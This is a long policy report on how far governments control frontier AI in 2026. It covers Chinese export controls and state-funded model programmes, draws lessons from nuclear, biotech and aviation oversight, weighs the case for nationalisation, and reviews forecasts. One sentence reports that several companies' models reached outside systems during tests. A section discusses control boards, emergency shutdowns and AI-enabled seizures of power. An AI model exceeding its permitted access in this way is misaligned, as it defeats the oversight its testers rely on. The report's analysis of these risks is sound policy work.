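In the summer of 2026 Chinese officials discussed much stricter limits on exports than they later proposed. Three unnamed people told The Straits Times that the commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One of them said officials had also talked about limiting who could fund AI start-ups and making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

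On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to transfers of restricted technology abroad, such as installing a model on foreign servers, but not to technology that is already public or to foreigners using a Chinese model through a website or app. The 23 technologies are part of a draft list of 40, and the government would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

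The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but the requirement to register some transfers took effect immediately. Within a week, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The Chinese draft is narrower in one respect than the US directive of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two running models. The draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese AI services but control who gets the technology behind them. This suits China, whose developers are winning foreign customers with low prices. It also suggests that commercial interests can limit state control even where companies have little legal protection from the state.

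### Why Beijing may not need to nationalise

The Cairo Review argues that China has less reason to seize its AI developers than many Americans assume, because it can already influence them in many other ways, an approach the essay calls "state steering". The essay predicts that even in a crisis, the government would first tighten licensing, compel developers to give it access and issue direct instructions. It would nationalise a developer only if these measures failed, or if one company became both essential and unmanageable.

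The argument is plausible, and the Manus case supports it, since officials got what they wanted without owning anything. But it is hard to test, because if the government never nationalises a developer, that could mean either that its other tools work well or that it never wanted more control. A case like the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which a developer refused a demand and carried on, would be a better test. No Chinese developer is known to have done this openly, but such a dispute would probably stay private.

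The essay also argues that heavier state control would slow Chinese developers down, because they need elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A developer that answered mainly to officials could lose its best people and fall behind, even if the state gave it plenty of computing power. Hart and colleagues' model is consistent with this argument, because public managers in the model have weaker incentives to improve a product.

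An American government could not stop a developer's staff from resigning, but China can stop them from going abroad. That weakens the argument about lost talent, though engineers who stay can still join another company or work less hard. According to InternetUA's account of a Bloomberg report, the curbs may also push ambitious specialists to leave China early in their careers, before they are important enough for officials to notice.

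So far there is little sign that control has stopped Chinese progress. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, during the discussions about restricting advanced models, and planned to let anyone download it within days. British and American government testers had it attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. It succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models, which were tested without their usual safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity* reports these results and describes the gap as real but narrowing. Some of the gap is probably due to American limits on chip exports, so it does not measure how much China's own controls have held back its developers. The travel rules are also too new to have had much effect.

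### States without a leading developer

All fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China, which together control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski cite these figures in *Sovereign by necessity* and conclude that no other state is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

Other governments still have some power over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules and, if necessary, order its model off the market. But the Commission cannot keep a model available if the US or Chinese government cuts it off. After the June directive, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might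 disappear overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The example fits Ding and Dafoe's argument about dependency, but frontier AI is harder to duplicate because the cost of keeping up rises every year. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

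But older capabilities quickly get cheaper. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a reduction of roughly 23-fold in three years. A government can therefore afford to build a model like last year's. It can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, or adapt one to a national language for less than $10 million.

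A downloaded model keeps working whatever a foreign government does, which makes it useful insurance. But users may not get later versions, because Beijing could withhold future models and, according to reports in July 2026, Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies.

### Public money for computing and models

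Public programmes range from a university project to some of the largest AI investments in the world.

| Programme | Budget or target | What it provides | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | Seven large computing centres | Imported chips |
| Switzerland's Apertus | About 20 million francs in grants for the wider programme, plus public computing | An open model for research and business | Imported chips |
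| United Arab Emirates | Reportedly about $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | The Falcon models and a planned five-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions |

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the figures for the gigafactories in November 2026, according to Xinhua. Earlier plans were for four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each. At that size, seven centres would have 700,000 chips, compared with the 550,000 that *Sovereign by necessity* attributes to Colossus 2, a single site run by Elon Musk's company. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend €30 billion in about two weeks. The centres could help European researchers and companies a great deal, but they would not by themselves put Europe at the frontier.

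Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open to everyone. The largest version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed at six times the product of the two:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

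Switzerland's public model, Apertus, was trained with about a sixteenth of the computing power at which American developers had to report a model in 2023. Apertus gives Switzerland full control over how a public model is built, but not over the models most Swiss people use. Since anyone can download Apertus, the state also has little control over how others use it.

The United Arab Emirates has spent heavily on AI but is less independent than that spending suggests. Its government funds the institute that develops the Falcon models. To get American chips and a partnership on its new AI campus, it accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The Emirati state owns a larger share of its country's AI industry than the US government owns of America's, but the US government helps decide how the Emirati industry can grow.

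Rising public ownership in these countries is therefore weak evidence that states take control of private developers as AI becomes more important. China restricts companies that already exist, while Switzerland and the Emirates pay for capacity that private companies had not built there. AI's importance is probably one reason all three states act, but only China gains more say over models at or near the frontier.

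### Does the claim hold outside the United States?

The events of 2026 suggest that state control grows with AI's importance outside the United States too. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, and by early summer the American and Chinese governments were both considering new controls on their own developers' models. Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that the United States might use it against China. Despite their very different political systems, both governments responded to the same advance by turning to export controls instead of nationalisation.

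The American and Chinese cases are not independent tests, because each government was watching the other, much as in the study of US–China rivalry that Hall and Yonk summarise. Some of China's response may therefore have been to American policy rather than to the technology. More foreign reporting on Chinese AI could also make control seem to have grown faster than it did.

A country's political system explains its starting level of control better than AI's importance does. China required registration in 2023, before its models were close to the frontier, while the United States, which had far more capable models, asked only for reports. AI has also become more important to countries such as France, but their governments have gained little control over frontier development because it takes place elsewhere.

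## Does state control give the public oversight?

China's government can keep a chatbot off the market, but Chinese citizens have little say in how officials use that power. A democratic government can also control a technology without much public oversight. The US Atomic Energy Commission had more power over its technology than almost any other American agency has had in peacetime, and it used some of that power to hide embarrassing information from the public. American airlines are private companies, but public bodies investigate their accidents and can ground their aircraft.

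### An agency that promoted what it regulated

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to make weapons, encourage a private nuclear power industry and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties were incompatible within a single agency. The commission's officials worried that strict rules would discourage investors. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it could develop.

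In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced type of nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was under review, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The Commission refused to show Michigan's governor the experts' report and approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, some of its fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped.

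Congress reacted in 1957 by giving the expert panel a permanent legal basis, making its reports on licence applications public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The Commission opposed all three changes but accepted them because they were part of an insurance bill that the industry badly wanted. Congressional staff had also considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work.

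Walker and Wellock credit the Commission's regulators with high standards and cautious assumptions, but the Commission put other work ahead of regulation. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while their staff grew by about 50%. The Commission also diverted money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the more advanced type.

In late 1970 and early 1971, tests on a small model of a reactor core suggested that emergency cooling might not work. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the model, without reaching the core. The model was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, so the tests did not prove that working reactors were unsafe. The Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

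### Fallout and human experiments

The Commission also tested nuclear weapons, which gave it a reason to play down the danger of fallout, the radioactive dust that the explosions spread. Fallout became a national controversy during the 1950s, and scientists disagreed sharply about the risk. Professional bodies of radiation experts lowered their recommended limits, and the Commission adopted the new limits from 1961. Public argument could therefore change the Commission's rules, even when the Commission controlled much of the evidence.

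People living near the Nevada test site had less success. In 1980, almost thirty years after testing began, a House subcommittee found that the government had known of the hazards to people downwind but had not adequately protected them, according to the Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*.

The Commission also kept medical experiments secret to protect itself. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project had injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body retains and excretes it. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of these patients. A few weeks later the new Commission took over, and one of its officials blocked the report, warning of a "devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. *The AEC's Reaction*, from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' federal inquiry in the 1990s, describes this exchange.

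A 1947 Commission memo made the policy general, calling for secrecy about any human experiment that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" (quoted in Deseret News, *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy*, 1994). Until at least April 1949, public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical reports before release. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments adds that some officials may have sincerely believed that bad publicity would endanger national security.

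Also in 1947, the Commission adopted rules that required written consent and a reasonable hope of benefit to the patient. The plutonium injections had met neither condition, so the new rules became a reason to keep them secret. A fuller report on the injections, written in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971, although the Commission's safety procedures relied on its findings. The inquiry judged in its final report, quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation.

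### A powerful committee with the same goal

Congress had unusually strong means of checking the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Davis, 2004) describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had 18 members from both houses and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. By law, the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and some decisions had to wait thirty days to give Congress time to block them.

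The Joint Committee shared little of what it learned with the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the armed forces had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee's members were also committed to nuclear power. They forced the Commission to be more open about the Lake Erie reactor, but they pressed it to get reactors built faster. Secrecy made this bias harder to correct because the members of Congress most likely to object lacked the information they needed.

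Other committees took over parts of its work as public doubts about nuclear safety grew. The U.S. Congress abolished it in a law approved in September 1977.

### The split of 1974

Pressure to break up the Commission came largely from people it did not control. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the Commission funded, estimated that the Commission's radiation limits could allow 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most radiation experts thought this far too high, because the whole population could never receive the maximum dose. The Commission still proposed cutting permitted emissions from reactors by a factor of about 100. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Commission had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law by reviewing the effects of nuclear plants too narrowly.

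According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. Critics wanted a stricter regulator, while President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the 1973 oil embargo partly to speed up reactor licensing. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law creating the NRC and a separate energy research agency on 11 October 1974, and that both opened the following January.

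A separate regulator could still miss serious problems. In 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had brought the reports together and passed on the lessons. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating problems and placed at least two inspectors at each site.

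The NRC's authority covered commercial reactors but not the government's nuclear weapons plants. The weapons plants went to the energy research agency and later to the Department of Energy, which largely regulated its own safety. Congress created an independent safety board for them in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. The state's own plants therefore have weaker outside supervision than private power stations, which the NRC can shut down.

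### Recombinant DNA

The rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms, began with the scientists who used it. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because a modified microbe might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions.

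The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, required weakened microbes for riskier work, and banned some experiments. An advisory committee reviewed difficult cases, mostly in public, and later gained more members from outside science.

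The NIH could enforce these rules by withdrawing grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval and lost research funding as a result. But a company that took no federal money could legally ignore the rules. Several bills in Congress in 1977 would have covered private firms, but none passed.

In 1980 the NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead. Drug companies such as Eli Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production, probably to avoid lawsuits, hostile local councils and stricter laws. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had gone further in 1977. After a review by a board of local residents, it made the federal rules, with some additions, binding on every public and private laboratory in the city.

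Later, existing laws on pesticides and medicines gave federal regulators direct power over many companies' products. In 1985 Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, injected modified bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. The bacteria protected plants from frost, so they counted as a pesticide. When the Environmental Protection Agency found out, it suspended the company's permit for a field test and imposed a $20,000 fine, which it later reduced. The NIH could not have fined a company that did not depend on its grants.

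Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the NIH promoted the research it regulated, but its record was much better. It probably helped that meetings were open and that other scientists could repeat experiments and criticise the rules. The NIH may also have had an easier task, because the feared epidemics never came and it could relax its rules from 1978. Losing a research grant would be little threat to frontier AI developers, which rely on private investment and sales.

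### Aviation safety

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes American aviation safety rules, approves aircraft designs and can ground aircraft. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can demand evidence and it publishes its findings, but the FAA does not have to follow its recommendations.

In the early 1930s the Commerce Department regulated airlines, investigated crashes and ran the radio beacons that guided pilots. When a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, the department blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation aids. Congress tried several arrangements for investigating crashes over the next four decades. In 1974, the year it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, it made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which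 contains the Federal Aviation Administration.

Good investigators are not enough if the regulator ignores them. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, though the pilots landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA accepted the manufacturer's informal promise instead of ordering them. In March 1974 another DC-10's cargo door failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

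The FAA also had a duty to promote aviation. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. The FAA continued to depend on manufacturers for expertise, and Boeing employees did much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX. One of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. When a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft within a day and later limited Boeing's production.

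The NTSB also investigates services that the government runs, including the FAA's air traffic control. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people and ending almost sixteen years without a major crash of an American airliner. Within weeks, the NTSB reported that the FAA's own data contained more than 15,000 cases since 2021 of helicopters and airliners flying close to each other near the airport. A state-run service can therefore face effective scrutiny if a separate body investigates it.

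That independence is not secure. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, and Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC. Investigators and regulators who expect to lose their jobs for criticising the government may criticise it less.

### What made oversight work

| | Regulator separate from promoter | Access to information | Outside experts | Power to stop an activity |
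|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial reactors, 1954–1974 | No | Good for the regulator, poor for the public | A panel, with public reports from 1957 | Yes |
| Commercial reactors since 1975 | Yes | Inspectors at each site after 1979 | The same panel | Yes |
| Government weapons plants since 1988 | Only the safety board | The board can inspect | Members of the board | Not for the board |
| Recombinant DNA under the NIH | No | Mostly public meetings, but companies could stay away | An advisory committee | Mainly by withdrawing grants |
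| Aviation since 1996 | Yes | The NTSB can demand evidence | The NTSB's investigators | Yes, for the FAA |

The power to stop an activity does little good if the people who hold it want the activity to go ahead, as at Lake Erie. Information alone was not enough to save the passengers near Paris. The NTSB had already identified the problem with the door. Outside experts were useful because they had less at stake. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel also pressed it to study whether molten fuel could break out of the largest reactors. But experts could influence the public only when their advice was made public.

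These are a few well-known cases with very different hazards, so they cannot prove that any one feature is essential. The NIH, for example, managed fairly well without a separate regulator. But neither ownership nor the strength of the state's powers explains the differences between the cases. The Atomic Energy Commission had ample power over reactors, yet the public learned about some of its worst decisions only decades later.

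### The case against private control

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the public has no control over AI companies that may be endangering everyone. He points out that outsiders cannot see inside these companies, so they cannot tell whether warnings of catastrophe are sincere or a way to attract investors. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Ackerman wants the government to seize the companies without paying the owners, although the Constitution requires compensation.

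The complaint about accountability is strong, because a chief executive can take a risk on behalf of millions of people who never agreed to it and cannot vote the executive out. Ackerman also objects to a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, since a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to worry when a company helps write the rules for its own regulator.

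The best reply is that confiscating AI developers would give the government control of their secrets without ensuring that the public learns them. Ackerman himself warns that AI is becoming embedded in the security services, and his newsletter, Forever Wars, has criticised the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Seizure might well give the Pentagon more influence over the developers and more reason to classify their work. An inspector with access to every model, a duty to publish and the power to halt a release would address his complaint more directly.

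Ackerman could answer that the companies are too powerful to let Congress create such an inspector. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race already makes restraints on AI companies look unpatriotic. But companies that can stop Congress from creating an inspector could probably also stop it from confiscating their property.

### The case against government control

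Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks government control would bring favouritism and censorship. If officials owned part of an AI company or chose which developers to support, he argues, companies would compete to please them instead of their customers. He notes that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, and fears officials could apply similar pressure to change the output of AI models.

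Thierer cites the history of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where airlines could fly and what they could charge. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board in the 1970s, concluded that it was protecting airlines from competition at passengers' expense, and he helped to abolish it. The example is a convincing warning about price controls and protected markets. But when Congress closed the board, it kept the FAA to regulate safety, because competition on fares did not guarantee that airlines would maintain their aircraft properly.

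The best reply to Thierer is that officials can censor companies they do not own. One of his own examples is Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage. The broadcasters are private, and the threat works because the licensing rules leave so much to officials' judgement. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which a judge thought was probably retaliation for criticism, did not involve ownership either. Clear legal limits and quick access to a court would protect speech under public or private ownership. For example, a safety regulator could be allowed to block models that help people attack power grids but not to judge the political content of models' answers.

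Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation, so his argument does not rule out such a regulator. His argument is much stronger against a government stake in a company that answers millions of people's questions, because a shareholder with a veto could demand a different answer without a legal reason.

Ownership can also give an agency the wrong priorities. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) warns that countries racing to control AI are putting military control ahead of human welfare. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly put weapons and reactor development ahead of safety regulation.

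### One project under one government

Some people have proposed that the United States merge frontier AI development into a single government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Whoever controlled it might be able to control everyone else. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Obedient AI systems could make their cooperation unnecessary.

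*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether it is a good idea. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid the project to train a larger model or use a new one internally. Before each major stage, the developers would have to give the board evidence that the stage was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse partly bases the board on the one that oversees nuclear weapons plants, but its decisions, unlike that board's, would be binding.

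Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped at once, but keeping it stopped would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could also challenge decisions anonymously through a representative, which might have helped critics inside the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. An internal audit team would check the project's safety methods, and another team would estimate the risk without being responsible for managing it. Intelligence about foreign rivals would come from a separate office, because developers might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

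These measures include most of what worked in nuclear power and aviation, but they deal mainly with accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power largely outside the paper's scope. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, not how the government should use it, so a president could obtain a model that passed every test and use it to spy on opponents. The paper proposes a plan for responding to an "internal coup", including emergency shutdowns or military intervention, but the armed forces would be a poor safeguard against a coup by their commander-in-chief.

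The best reply to the worry about concentration is that a few private companies already hold this power, and the public has less control over them than it would have over a project under a board created by Congress. A single project could also apply one set of safety limits without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it, although competition with China would remain.

But several developers can check one another. The warning that led to the June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, a separate company. A secret project with no domestic competitors would lose that source of information, and Congress would have to replace it. Congress could start by sending the board's findings to several committees with different interests, so that no single group of members could withhold them from the rest, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy withheld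 information.

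## Will frontier AI development move into the public sector?

A single government AI project of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse wants to make safer is still only a proposal. People have predicted something like it since at least 2014, but most published forecasts now put the chance of a government takeover well below 50%. The leading American developers will more likely stay private while the government gains more say over some of their work, especially work for the armed forces. A major war or a collapse in private funding could change this quickly.

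### Predictions of a government project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that came close to building an AI far more capable than any person, because so much would be at stake for their security. Officials would have to notice the project in time, and Bostrom doubted that intelligence agencies were looking very hard.

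Officials have since had plenty of warning. In early June 2026, according to The Cairo Review, Anthropic published an essay arguing that AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. That month the Trump administration set up voluntary tests and restricted two of the company's models for eighteen days, but it did not try to take the company over. Bostrom may still be right, since officials may not have believed a breakthrough was near. His prediction will fail if they come to believe one is near and still leave the work to private companies.

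Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, partly because he thought no start-up could protect such a powerful technology from foreign spies. He thought the government could work with the companies through contracts, as the Pentagon does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without having to own them. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, similarly describes a close partnership by 2027, in which the government controls the leading developer's main decisions on training and release.

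Neither deadline has passed. Washington became much more worried about AI in 2026, but by December there was no public sign of such a project. Aschenbrenner's definition is loose enough that a few large classified contracts might satisfy it, so people will probably disagree about whether he was right.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The government would offer AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and public money. Congress had not adopted the proposal by December 2026, and the need for public money has become less obvious as private spending on AI has grown.

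Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat an American national project as one of four possible futures. They expected governments to become more involved as AI became more important militarily and economically, and so found no credible account of how light regulation could last. Nineteen months later, the United States still regulated AI lightly, apart from the eighteen-day restriction in June.

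### Predictions of control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke, who introduced the idea of soft nationalisation in 2024, thought the US government would take ownership only as a last resort. American politicians usually prefer private competition, and several leading developers belong to, or depend on, some of the world's largest companies. Google's AI work, for example, is hard to separate from the rest of its business. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine milder tools until their security concerns were met. In one of their scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers in 2027, and the government responds with fairly light controls. In another, news of a Chinese breakthrough in 2029 leads to stronger controls.

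Critics object that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as a normal industry, and that a government afraid of superintelligence would find the money and change the law. The funding of the Manhattan Project makes this plausible. But even a frightened government would need a reason to own an AI company rather than give it binding orders.

Cheng and Katzke's prediction has been more accurate than the others so far. The government has used export controls, purchasing power and informal pressure, and it owns none of the leading developers. But its control has not grown step by step as they expected. The government dropped the reporting requirement in 2025 and followed the June directive with a voluntary accord.

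The Cairo Review essay also expects control to grow in stages under private ownership. After the dispute over Fable 5, it doubted that officials could go on improvising release decisions, and thought further incidents would strengthen the case for a formal review process. Within weeks, several companies' models reached outside systems during tests, but the administration still chose a voluntary accord. The bills now in Congress could still prove the essay right. Its other suggestion, that soft nationalisation may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, fits 2026 better.

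### What could trigger a takeover

The essay lists four events that could push Washington towards directing frontier development or even owning it:

- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biology
- officials learn about a major training run or a jump in ability too late
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- a foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, threatens America's lead

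The first had arguably happened by mid-2026, when Claude Mythos showed what AI could do in hacking. The third was at least under way. Grogan reports that a military system that included Claude suggested and prioritised targets during the American campaign in Iran. The opening phase struck about a thousand targets in 24 hours. Around the same time, the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic, Claude's developer, from its supply chain. These events increased the pressure on Anthropic but did not lead to a takeover, so they are probably not enough by themselves.

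For China, The Cairo Review names five possible triggers:

- a developer becomes indispensable but resists the state's guidance
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- a military crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan
- American developers make a dangerous advance while China still depends on private firms with other priorities
- developers move too much of their computing or ownership abroad

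Chinese officials reportedly saw Mythos as something like the fourth, and they responded by discussing export controls, not nationalisation.

These nine triggers do not include a shortage of money, although that is what brought Rolls-Royce into state ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, adds this trigger. In November 2025, according to Grogan, OpenAI's finance chief suggested federal loan guarantees for AI infrastructure, which is how a request for help might begin. After heavy criticism, Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres.

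Some politicians are at least considering nationalisation. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as early contingency planning.

### What forecasters expect

The most careful estimate comes from a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025). Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy made estimates, read and discussed one another's reasons, and revised their estimates. They considered AIR-10, an AI system that would let leading research teams improve algorithms ten times as fast.

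Assuming that an American developer would be the first to build AIR-10, and would do so by the end of 2035, participants estimated the probability that it "is built and acquired via a USG-led project" (USG is the US government). A project counted only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model to use as it wished.

The average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The 34% was made up of:

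| Form of government project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories in a government-led consortium | 14% |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| A private project that the government nationalises partway through | 4% |
| One private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Participants who thought a government project was likely cited competition with China and the state's record of backing risky technologies. Others thought AIR-10 might arrive too quickly, and with too little drama, for the government to organise a project in time. They also mentioned tight budgets, a lack of government expertise and a political preference for private companies. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%, and the discussion hardly changed their minds.

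The organisers also gave them data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of technologies with uses across the economy, 57% of dual-use technologies and 78% of megaprojects. If all the groups are equally relevant, a simple statistical model puts the chance of a government-led AIR-10 at 59%. The participants' much lower figure seems more sensible. The megaprojects each cost more than 0.1% of US output, about $32 billion today, and private companies already spend far more than that on AI. The data also come from lists of important or ambitious technologies, so they share some of the selection problems that Geddes describes.

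Prediction sites offer more recent figures. Metaculus collects forecasts, Manifold users bet play money, and Kalshi traders bet real money. PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI report Kalshi's prices.

| What would have to happen | Source and date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The US government will "take control of any US AI company or project before 2029" | Metaculus, November 2025 | 20% |
| It will have "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030 | Kalshi, March 2026 (PredictMarketCap) | 37% |
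| The same | Kalshi, June 2026 (Octagon AI) | 40% |
| It will "take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030" | Manifold, November 2024 | 37% |
| The same | Manifold, February 2026 | 21% |
| It will "functionally seize control of Anthropic" by the end of 2027 | Manifold, April 2026 | 14% |
| The group that builds the first AGI will "be part of a nationalized organization" | Metaculus, December 2024 | 12% |

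These numbers are weak evidence. Kalshi's traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by June, and hardly anyone had bet on the Anthropic question. Kalshi's estimate was also almost twice Metaculus's for a similar event, and one extra year is unlikely to explain the difference. None of the figures is more recent than June 2026, so they largely do not reflect the accord, the midterm elections and the new bills.

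Manifold's definitions differ for OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, it requires "direct managerial authority" over the company or its main technologies, so a temporary ban on a release would not count. For Anthropic, it also counts the power to override the company's leaders on the "deployment of AI models". Someone could argue that the June directive met that condition, although Anthropic's shareholders still owned the company and its managers kept their jobs.

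### Atomic bomb, internet or fighter jet?

People who want nationalisation often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. AI resembles the bomb only in some ways, so it helps to compare them feature by feature.

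| | Frontier AI, 2026 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Internet, 1995 | Private defence contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian demand | Very large | Almost none yet | Growing fast | None for most weapons |
| Physical bottleneck | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Plutonium and enriched uranium | No scarce material | Specialised factories |
| Ease of copying | Easy for a finished model, hard for the next one | Hard without the material | Easy, because the standards were public | Hard |
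| Number of firms | A handful at the frontier | No private owners | Many | A few large ones |
| Source of finance | Investors and customers | The government | The government, then companies | Mostly government orders |
| Dependence on staff | High, and staff can leave | High, but contractors found replacements | Low, because many people had the skills | High, and many have security clearance |
| Foreign rivals | China, not far behind | The Soviet Union, three years from a bomb | No obvious race | Other major military powers |
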